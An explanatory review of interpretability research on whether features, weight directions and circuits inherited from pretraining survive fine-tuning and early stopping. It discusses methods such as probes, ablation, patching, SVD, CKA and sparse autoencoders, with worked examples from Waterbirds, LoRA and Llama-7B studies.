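# Do components inherited from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, and does early stopping remove them?

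## What pretraining leaves behind and what it means to persist

Many neural networks are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and fit the network to a very large, general body of data. For example, a language model learns to predict the next token of web text, and an image model learns to label photographs. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the resulting weights for a narrower purpose, such as answering customers' questions or telling one kind of bird from another. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining because the network already contains working parts, such as detectors for edges, fur or negation. Some inherited parts are unwelcome. A language model may tie occupations to a gender, and an image model may tie an animal to the scenery it usually stands in. It therefore matters whether such parts survive fine-tuning and whether stopping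 fine-tuning early removes them, though both answers depend on what "survive" means.

Fine-tuning covers a family of procedures. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for continued training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each weight update) often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. W₀ stays the same, but the layer may behave quite differently once BA is added.

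Developers choose the training signal separately. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply inputs paired with the outputs they want. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the answer that raters preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

Jain and colleagues list three things fine-tuning might do to an unwanted pretrained capability. It could delete the capability, add a small transformation on top of it, such as a negation, or amplify another capability that then overrides it. All three may produce the same answers on a set of test prompts, so researchers look inside the network to tell them apart.

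### Components, from one direction to a circuit

A component is any part of the network that researchers can identify and track. At the smallest scale, a weight direction is a pattern of weights in a layer's matrix that responds to one combination of the layer's inputs. A neuron is a single unit of a layer that outputs one number. An attention head moves information between positions in the input of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For instance, a "previous token head" copies each token's content to the next position.

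A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of water in a scene. A feature need not sit in one neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a feature as a direction across many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places this complication, called polysemanticity, among the foundations of the field. By mid-2024, researchers could find feature directions in models with billions of parameters by using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into a long list of such directions.

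A circuit is a set of components that work together to perform one task. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a previous token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Circuits in real models are messier, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically show only that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, without claiming that it is the smallest such circuit.

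### Present, doing the same job, or deciding the answer

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, the standard test for classifiers that separate waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset combines bird photographs with separate pictures of land and water. Waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Suppose someone fine-tunes a pretrained image network on these data, and pretraining has left the network with a background detector, a unit that fires on open water.

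"The detector persists" could mean that it is still present, either with roughly its old weights or with the difference between water and land still readable at its layer. It could mean that the detector keeps its functional role, firing on water but not on land. Or it could mean that the model's prediction depends on it, so that changing the detector's output changes the predicted bird.

Each of these can hold without the next. If fine-tuning leaves the detector's weights alone but changes the layers before it, the detector receives different inputs and may begin to fire on pale grey plumage. In that case, it is still present but has lost its role. If fine-tuning instead sets the final layer's weight on the detector to zero, the detector still fires on every lake, but no prediction depends on it.

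*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes something close to that last case. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst was 73.8%, rising to 93.7% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. When background predicted the bird in every training image, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds well, but its answers still often depended on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images where background did not predict the bird. Every component below that layer kept the same weights and responses, yet accuracy on the worst combination rose sharply.

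That experiment doesn't show how much of the background information came from ImageNet and how much the network learned during fine-tuning. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, test inheritance more directly. They located the background direction in DINOv2, a pretrained image model, before any fine-tuning, using 64 birds each shown against both water and land. They then trained all the weights on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird always matched, adding one of several penalties on the output's dependence on that direction. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Three of the penalties raised it to at least 93% while the original direction still separated water from land almost perfectly, so the inherited feature remained in place although the output had largely stopped using it. Other penalties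 also removed the background information.

Unchanged behaviour also doesn't show that a component persisted. If a fine-tuned classifier relies on backgrounds as heavily as its base model did, it may have kept the old background detector, or fine-tuning may have overwritten that detector and produced a new one from the same skewed data.

### Measuring presence

The evidence of presence that is easiest to compute is weight distance, such as the size of the change relative to the starting weights, ‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖. It needs no data and applies to any layer, but it counts all changes alike, whatever their effect on the output. In a two-class ResNet-50, zeroing the last layer's weights on one detector changes only two of more than twenty million numbers, yet the output no longer depends on that detector. Weights can also change a lot along directions that real images never excite without affecting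 the output on those images.

Probes use activations instead. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict some property of the inputs, here water or land, from a layer's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is available at that layer. It does not show that the model uses the information, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, because the probe's training does not involve the model's own task. High accuracy also does not always reflect what the model has learned, since probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise. One remedy Belinkov reviews is a control task with randomised labels. Researchers subtract the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones and call the difference selectivity.

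Probes can also miss information that is present, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence of deletion. Fel and colleagues applied an erasure method that equalises the average activations of water and land images at one layer of DINOv2. A newly trained linear probe then scored 0.59 at that layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again.

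Researchers can test for an inherited component by training a new probe on the fine-tuned model or by reusing the base model's probe without retraining. A new probe shows that background information exists somewhere in the layer, but only the reused probe tests whether that information still lies along the old direction.

### Testing roles

To learn what a component computes, researchers feed the network many inputs and look at which ones activate the component most, or where an attention head attends. They can then compare the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same inputs to see whether the component's role has changed. The apparent role depends heavily on the inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, whose top-activating sentences suggested one concept in one dataset and different concepts in others,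 though the model was the same. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the problem partly to looking only at the strongest activations. A neuron that activates strongly on water and more weakly on snow and overcast sky would look like a pure water detector. An apparent change of role after fine-tuning may also come from the inputs if the base model and the fine-tuned model were tested on different datasets.

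### Testing reliance by intervention

Examining weights, training probes and running role tests all leave the network running normally. Testing whether the model relies on a component requires intervening in the network. Ablation does this by removing the component's normal output and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the value it took on another input.

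Activation patching is more selective. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one component's output with the saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. In the bird classifier, the researcher would copy the detector's output from a lake photograph into the run on a forest photograph. Researchers can also copy activations between a base model and its fine-tuned descendant. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input could change the interpretation of the results.

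Ablation and patching can give different results for the same component. If a network has two background detectors and either is enough to produce "waterbird", removing one changes nothing because the other still works, but switching one on in a forest photograph flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that an idealised model can have sets of components where patching any one of them flips the decision but ablating any one does not. In trained networks, later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where this made up for about 70% of what was lost. Finding no effect from removing a component on its own is therefore poor evidence that the output does not rely on it.

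The most awkward weakness is that an intervention can give later layers activations unlike those they learned to work with. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation typically does this in networks trained without randomly skipped layers, and prefers resampling because every substituted value occurred naturally. But values that occur naturally on their own can still form an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example in which the activations of two neurons on one class of images fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. One image sits at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first image into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, so no image of that class produces it.

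Some of the damage after an ablation may come from the disturbance itself, regardless of what the component was computing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares each mean ablation with a dummy disturbance of the same size at the same place, with its channels shuffled so that it no longer matches the block's output. Across the blocks of one small image classifier, accuracy under the real ablation and the dummy differed on average by less than 0.05 percentage points. In another, DeiT-Small, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the dummy. The difference was small in the first network partly because no single block mattered much there. But removing all blocks of one type at once, in that network and larger versions of it, reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block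 separately.

Patching can also mislead, because it can produce the expected answer by a route that the model never takes on normal inputs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four language models and found that methods which search for the most effective direction to patch readily used them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units working outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when the search could not use the main directions. Checking for units outside their normal range is also unreliable, because some routes keep every unit within it. On this evidence, simple patches with natural values look reasonably safe, but directions found by optimisation need a second test.

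### Early stopping, and the case for short runs

Early stopping ends training before convergence. The practitioner keeps some data out of the weight updates and computes the loss on them at regular intervals, often after each epoch (a full pass through the training set). Whenever this loss reaches a new low, the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights. Training stops after a set number of evaluations in a row without a new low, called the patience. For example, with one evaluation per epoch, a patience of three and the lowest loss after epoch 4, training ends after epoch 7 and the program restores the weights from epoch 4. Some papers use the term more loosely. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, trained for a small, fixed number of epochs.

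People usually stop training early to prevent overfitting, because a network tends to fit broad patterns first and the quirks of individual examples later. A short run may also prevent some unwanted habits that the fine-tuning data would teach. But a detector inherited from pretraining is present before the first update, so a short run leaves less time to remove it.

The Waterbirds results give some reason for caution about early stopping. With ordinary fine-tuning, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% at convergence and 6.7% after the short run, while average accuracy differed much less, at 97.3% and 93.8%. When they changed the objective to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, the short run had the higher worst-group accuracy, at 86.0% against 76.9%. The ordinary short run had not fitted the exceptions in its training data either, where its worst-group accuracy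 was 7.1%. A patience rule would not necessarily have prevented this, because waterbirds on land make up about one training image in 86, and in a held-out set with the same proportions they would hardly affect the loss used to decide when to stop.

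## How far fine-tuning moves weights and internal features

The relative distance ‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖ measures how far fine-tuning has moved a weight matrix, but not whether the layer still responds to the same input patterns. To check that, researchers split the matrix into separate directions and compare them before and after fine-tuning.

### Splitting a weight matrix into directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions and the columns of U are output directions, and the columns within each matrix are at right angles to one another. Σ holds one non-negative number, the singular value, for each pair of input and output directions, in descending order. For each pair, a layer with weight matrix W multiplies the part of its input that lies along the input direction by the singular value and outputs the result along the output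 direction. The layer's full output is the sum of these results.

For example, the matrix W₀ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and its singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The input and output directions coincide here only because the matrix is symmetric.

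If fine-tuning adds 0.5 to all four entries, the singular values become 4 and 1 while the singular vectors stay the same, so the layer responds more strongly along a direction it already had. If fine-tuning instead adds 1 to only the top-left entry, the leading direction turns by about 13 degrees, and its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The relative distance is 0.32 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish strengthening a direction from turning it.

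### The leading directions barely turn

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, applied this decomposition to more than thirty image and language models and their fine-tuned versions. Most of the language models had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using absolute cosine similarity, they compared each singular vector before fine-tuning with the vector of the same rank afterward. The vectors with the largest singular values stayed closely aligned. Alignment was weaker in deeper layers and for vectors with smaller singular values.

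The singular values also changed little in most models. In the last block of most of the image models, the list of singular values changed by less than about 3% of its original size. One exception was a ConvNeXt network pretrained to match images with captions, whose singular values changed by 77% and 102% in the two matrices measured.

Matching by rank may cause some of the weaker alignment further down the list. If two singular values are 3.00 and 2.99, a tiny update can reverse their order. Comparing first with first and second with second then gives a similarity near 0, although both directions persist. Such reversals are more likely further down the list, where singular values are usually closer together.

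Yu and colleagues also tested whether the small rotations of the singular vectors mattered. In BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and on a question-answering task, they restored the pretrained singular vectors but kept the fine-tuned singular values. Performance hardly changed, whereas it fell substantially when they used random vectors or zeros instead. They then swapped the top 30 singular vectors between models fine-tuned for different tasks, including judging sentiment and grammaticality. This also had little effect overall and sometimes improved performance.

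These tests show that the models did not need the specific rotation that fine-tuning applied to their leading vectors. They are weaker evidence about which part of the weights holds the new skill. Yu and colleagues found that the top 30 vectors accounted for only 10 to 15% of the squared size of the weights in the ConvNeXt models they measured. If BERT is similar, swapping these vectors leaves most of each fine-tuned matrix unchanged. The random vectors are also a weak control, because they disturb the matrix far more than the nearly identical pretrained vectors do and are not orthogonal to the other directions. A dummy disturbance of matched size, like the one Kousar and Zia used for ablations, would be a fairer comparison.

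Removing the leading directions gives better evidence that they matter. Performance dropped quickly when Yu and colleagues deleted vectors from the top of the list, but on some tasks they could delete over 90% of the vectors, starting from the bottom, with negligible effect. They also froze the singular vectors of DeBERTa, another language model, and trained only a 300 by 300 block of coefficients in each feed-forward matrix of the last two layers. This gave an average score of 86.7 on a standard set of language tasks, against 88.3 for full fine-tuning, so inherited directions were enough for most of the performance. However, on MNLI, blocks from the middle or bottom of the list worked almost as well as blocks from the top, so the leading directions do not seem to be specially suited to learning new tasks.

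### Why they stay put

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Yu and colleagues measured the ratio of the singular values of the update, ΔW = W − W₀, to those of the pretrained matrix. The leading vector turned less when this ratio was smaller, and the ratios were generally small across their models. In a few cases the update was as large as the pretrained matrix along the leading direction, but that direction persisted because the update pointed the same way. The first change to the two-by-two matrix above is an example.

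They argue that stability also reflects a match between what the model has learned and the new task. As evidence, they fine-tuned a small image model twice on the same pictures, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. The singular vectors turned much faster and further with shuffled labels. This rules out the idea that continued training always leaves their directions unchanged. But a network has to memorise shuffled labels image by image, which may require larger updates, and larger updates turn the vectors more regardless of how well the task matches what the model has learned.

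Yu and colleagues also found that small vision transformers pretrained on more images kept their directions better through further training. They pretrained the models to fill in hidden patches of images, using between 1,000 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10. The result held whether the models were then trained to classify images or to fill in patches of new ones. But every pretraining run lasted 200 epochs, so models given the largest dataset also received about fifty times as many weight updates as those given the smallest. The experiment can't separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training, and its models are tiny compared with current language models.

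### LoRA adds strong directions of its own

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that the strongest directions of a weight matrix stay closer to the pretrained ones under full fine-tuning than under LoRA, even though LoRA leaves W₀ frozen. They compared the ten leading singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix, which for LoRA is the combined matrix W₀ + BA, with all the pretrained singular vectors. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every pretrained vector fell below a chosen threshold. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had one, while LoRA models had many, including versions of the language model LLaMA2-7B tuned on code or mathematics with adapters up to at least rank 256. At rank 2,048, the mathematics model had none.

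Any intruder is a mixture of the pretrained singular vectors, because the singular vectors of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix span every possible direction. Such a mixture can still have low similarity to each of them. An equal mixture of all 1,000, for example, has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with each. The intruder is new only in that the adapter has given great weight to a combination that pretraining had not singled out. An intruder that ranks first also pushes every old direction down one place. Matching vectors by rank would then show a large change even if every old direction survived, so Shuttleworth and colleagues searched the whole list of pretrained vectors for matches.

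They then multiplied the strongest intruder's contribution in each matrix by a factor λ, where 1 changes nothing and 0 removes it. They measured accuracy on the new task and forgetting, meaning the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text. In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 reduced test accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by a third. Scaling down a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

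Nobody retrained the model between the two measurements, yet part of the lost ability returned as soon as the new direction weakened, so the weights that supported that part must still have been there. A drop in an old skill after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning deleted the components that skill relies on.

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning when both trained on a single task, even at equal accuracy. But at high learning rates, LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and forgot more. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six tasks in sequence, each task added intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned ones.

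### Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights alone

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the weights that changed between public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference tuning, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

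Most of these reinforcement-learning runs started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Their unchanged weights match that intermediate model, which may differ from the base model in almost every weight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clearer test of what persists from pretraining because its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. After more than 8,000 steps, 86.0% of the base model's weights were unchanged.

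An update that changes few weights can still have high rank. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with non-zero entries only on its diagonal is 99.9% zeros but has full rank. A rank-8 LoRA update usually changes all million entries but acts along only eight directions. In four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the reinforcement-learning updates had on average over 99% of the maximum possible rank. The changed weights were spread at similar rates over nearly all matrices except the normalisation layers, which barely changed. If a fifth of the weights change and the changes are spread evenly, about 200 of a neuron's 1,000 incoming weights will be different. Most components will therefore contain some changed weights, even if most of the model's weights stay the same.

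How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had generated itself left 91.2% of one model's weights unchanged, whereas preference tuning on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged in two others. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that text to which the model already assigns high probability requires little change to its weights. A penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs made almost no difference; 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

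Some weights that appear unchanged may have received updates too small to show in the stored checkpoints. The checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of less than half that. The comparisons also relied largely on public checkpoints whose training settings differed, and a lower learning rate alone would make more updates too small to register.

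Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the changed weights form a real subnetwork by repeating two training runs with all other weights frozen. The new models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights were the same as in the originals. These percentages overstate how well the retrained weights matched, because the frozen weights were identical by construction. In the second run, the subnetwork made up roughly a fifth of the model, so the 9.5% of weights that differed were nearly half of the subnetwork, though all the differences were below 0.0001. The experiment shows that training can succeed with most weights frozen, but it does not establish that only one set of weights would work.

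The share of unchanged weights also depends on how long training lasts. In that second run, it fell during the early steps and then levelled off near 80%. Stopping sooner would have left more weights unchanged, but only slightly more unless training had stopped during those early steps.

### Reading features through a frozen dictionary

Weights determine what a layer can do, but a feature appears only when the model processes an input. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) followed features through fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the model before it was fine-tuned.

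Each sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, computes a score for each direction, and sets scores below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its remaining score, sums the results, and adds the offset back. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions. Researchers label a direction by looking at the texts that activate it, such as code or polite refusals. In Gemma 3 1B, the language model Chopra studied, an activation vector has 1,152 numbers, and the largest dictionary has 262,144 directions.

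Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks: sentence inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The model had already been through instruction tuning, so its features came from that stage as well as from pretraining. Chopra ran the same test inputs before and after fine-tuning and compared the raw activations and the dictionary scores.

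| Task | Raw activations, layer 22 | Dictionary scores, layer 7 | Dictionary scores, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

*Cosine similarity between the starting and fine-tuned models at the end of training, from Chopra. The model has 26 layers.*

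The two sets of numbers are compatible. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). Its cosine similarity with the original is 0.99, because the large first entry dominates. If the autoencoder treats that entry as a fixed offset, the rest changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. A similarity of 0.96 also allows a sizable difference, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 28% of their length.

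The dictionary scores may exaggerate the change. With a threshold of 1, a value that falls from 1.02 to 0.98 is set to zero, so a slight shift counts as the loss of a feature. An autoencoder trained on the starting model may also represent the fine-tuned model's activations poorly, and Chopra cites earlier work that found this kind of fragility. Comparing the scores with those from a random disturbance of the same size would help show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning. The study gives good evidence that raw similarity hides changes in features, but 0.557 is not a reliable estimate of how much the model changed.

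Chopra also reports that safety tuning disturbs earlier layers more than the other tasks do. He found the main directions in which activations had shifted, nudged the original activations along each one, and counted how many dictionary features switched on or off. He flagged the directions that switched unusually many features. Safety tuning had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, while the other tasks each had one at layer 7 and between one and five at layer 22.

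The evidence that safety tuning especially affects early layers is weak. Chopra lists the ten most affected features for each flagged direction, so the reported difference between 30 features and 10 only reflects three flagged directions rather than one. In the table above, safety tuning changed the dictionary scores more at layer 22 than at layer 7, where it changed them slightly less than inference or mathematics training did. Safety tuning may have spread its changes over more directions in early layers, but there is no sign that it made those changes larger.

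Four of the ten features listed at layer 22 after sentence-inference training related to computer code, which suggests an unwanted side effect because the training involves no programming. However, each list is short, and another language model assigned the labels.

### Low similarity with the information in place

In Chopra's study, raw activations stayed similar while features changed. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, by Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), reports nearly the reverse. They pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million non-embedding parameters, and fine-tuned them to answer questions about semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. For example, the dog is the agent in "The dog bit the child".

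To compare activations before and after, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the activations for n inputs into a matrix X for one model and a matrix Y for the other, with one row per input, and subtract the mean of each column. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula compares how the two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. If both place the same inputs close together and the same ones far apart, CKA is near 1. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant does not affect it, so two layers can score 1 even if no individual neuron has the same role in both.

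During full fine-tuning, CKA similarity to the pretrained model stayed high in the early layers but fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper ones. The pretrained layers already contained information about roles before fine-tuning. With those layers frozen and only the word embeddings and a linear output layer trained, the models scored 36 to 45 out of 100, depending on size, compared with 24 to 26 for frozen, randomly initialised layers and 45 to 66 for full fine-tuning. Because the trained embeddings could have supplied some of the gain over random layers, Griffiths and Musolesi also trained only the output layer and the embedding of one separator token. The gain remained statistically significant in the two largest models.

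CKA can fall close to 0.25 even when a layer retains all its old information. Suppose a layer represents sixteen uncorrelated properties with equal strength, and fine-tuning amplifies one of them until it dominates. CKA then falls towards 1/√16 = 0.25, although a linear probe could still read all sixteen properties. A CKA of 0.25 is therefore not enough to determine whether the fine-tuned models built on their inherited encoding of roles or replaced it. Reusing the pretrained model's probe on the fine-tuned model would be a more direct test.

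CKA can also mislead in the other direction, staying high after fine-tuning removes a feature. For example, a layer might have one unit that outputs 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds, and another that outputs 1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land. Suppose the test images contain all four combinations equally often. If fine-tuning sets the background unit to zero, the layer loses its background information, but the CKA between the original and fine-tuned layers is still 9/√82, or about 0.994 out of a maximum of 1, because the bird unit varies so much more.

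Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons associated with particular roles. They zeroed these neurons' weights in the pretrained models, then fine-tuned the models and measured the score for each role. Removing the time neurons lowered the time score by 2.4 to 4.9 points at every model size. Removing the agent neurons lowered the agent score in the two smaller models but raised it in the two larger ones, by 14.4 points in the largest. These figures come from single runs with very low baseline scores, though the agent effect also changed with model size in repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia. Because the models were fine-tuned after the removal, the experiment tests whether the neurons helped them learn the task, not whether a normally fine-tuned model relies on them.

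### An earlier warning from image models

Researchers had noticed problems with CKA several years before these studies. In *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023), Merlin, Nanda and colleagues studied a layer's invariances, meaning the changes to an image that barely affect its activations. For a given photograph, they used optimisation to construct a second image that produced nearly the same activations at one layer of the pretrained model. They then ran both images through the fine-tuned model. If the activations at that layer differed, the layer had lost some of its inherited invariance. To measure newly learned invariance separately, they constructed the second image using the fine-tuned model and tested the pair on the pretrained one.

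According to CKA, fine-tuning a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images barely changed its early layers. But the first two layers had lost and gained invariances about as much as the later ones. CKA also gives the same value whichever of the two models comes first, so it cannot separate forgetting from learning. A model pretrained on ImageNet changed more according to CKA than one pretrained on a smaller image collection, yet it lost fewer invariances in its later layers.

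Some invariances survived fine-tuning but moved to different layers. Those of layers 6 to 12 in the pretrained model matched layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned model better than they matched the same-numbered layers. Comparing layer 10 only with layer 10 would count such a move as a loss. In the later layers, forgetting peaked during the early epochs and then declined, so by this measure an early checkpoint can be further from the pretrained model than a finished one.

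Merlin and colleagues still used CKA to judge whether a model represented two images similarly, and the images they constructed may not resemble the model's inputs in practice. Their method measures a narrower property than CKA, but that property is closer to what a layer computes.

### From similarity to function

A small weight change limits how far a layer's output can move. For a fixed input h, an update ΔW moves the output by at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of h. In the two-by-two example, that singular value is 1 for both updates, so neither can move the output by more than the length of h. This limit applies only to a single layer with a fixed input. In a deep network, changes to earlier layers also alter the input h, and later layers may magnify a small difference enough to change the network's answer.

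Similarity between activations has no comparable guarantee, and it can be zero even when two functions are closely related. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sin x and sin² x. The first determines the second, yet over a full cycle their correlation and linear CKA are both zero. If fine-tuning turned one into the other, someone relying on linear CKA would conclude that nothing had survived.

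Yu and colleagues compared singular-vector similarity with accuracy across their fine-tuned models and found no consistent, statistically significant relation. They point to differences in training methods, since freezing a layer gives perfect similarity whether or not the model learns its task. Of all these measurements, the LoRA experiment provides the most evidence about function, because Shuttleworth and colleagues changed a specific direction and observed the effect on both old and new abilities. To learn whether an inherited component keeps its function, researchers need to intervene in the same way on components whose function they already know, using circuit comparisons and causal tests on answers.

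## Whether circuits keep their jobs after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) worked out what one circuit does in a 7-billion-parameter language model, then looked for it in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They concluded that fine-tuning improved the circuit without changing how it works. Later studies, some on tasks the starting model could barely do, found that fine-tuning rearranged circuits much more.

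### A circuit for tracking what is in a box

In the task, the model reads seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and then completes the sentence "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy. Each statement names the object before the box, while the question names the box first, so the model can't succeed by finding and copying the longest matching string.

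The base model, Llama-7B, was right 66% of the time. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, scored 67%. Two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning, both scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task about boxes.

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching, which replaces the signal on one connection instead of a component's whole output. They paired each problem with a scrambled one that had random objects, labels and question. They gave one connection its value from the scrambled run and measured how far the probability of the right object fell. They worked back from the output, first picking the attention heads whose direct connection to the answer mattered most, then the heads that fed those, and so on. This gave 90 heads in four groups. Dropping the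 heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance left 72, counting a head twice if it acts at two words.

Next they tested whether those 72 heads were enough. They kept the same 72 heads in all four models, mean-ablated every other attention head, left the feed-forward layers unchanged and measured accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Share recovered |
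|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (full) | 82% | 72% | 88% |

*Accuracy on the box task, from Prakash and colleagues. Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less.*

In the arithmetic models, the inherited circuit alone did better than the full Llama-7B, so the circuit's heads had become better at the task. But the last 9 or 10 points of those models' performance came from heads outside the circuit.

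To learn what each group of heads does, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs between problems chosen so that different hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose problem P asks about the third box in its list, while problem Q has other objects and labels and asks about the first box. If some heads' outputs are copied from P into the run on Q, the model will answer with P's object if those heads carry the object, and with the third object in Q's list if they carry a position. Another pair of problems tested for the box's label. An optimisation procedure chose which heads in each group to copy.

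All 40 heads that directly feed the answer carried the object, and Prakash and colleagues called them value fetchers. Most of the position transmitters (5 of 7) and position detectors (14 of 20) carried the object's place in the list. The last five heads, called structure readers, responded to none of the tests and were named only for where they attend.

The circuit seems to work in four steps. Structure readers gather information about the statement in which Box F first appeared. Position detectors, acting at the "F" in the question, compute the object's position in the list. Position transmitters carry that position to the last word of the question, where value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

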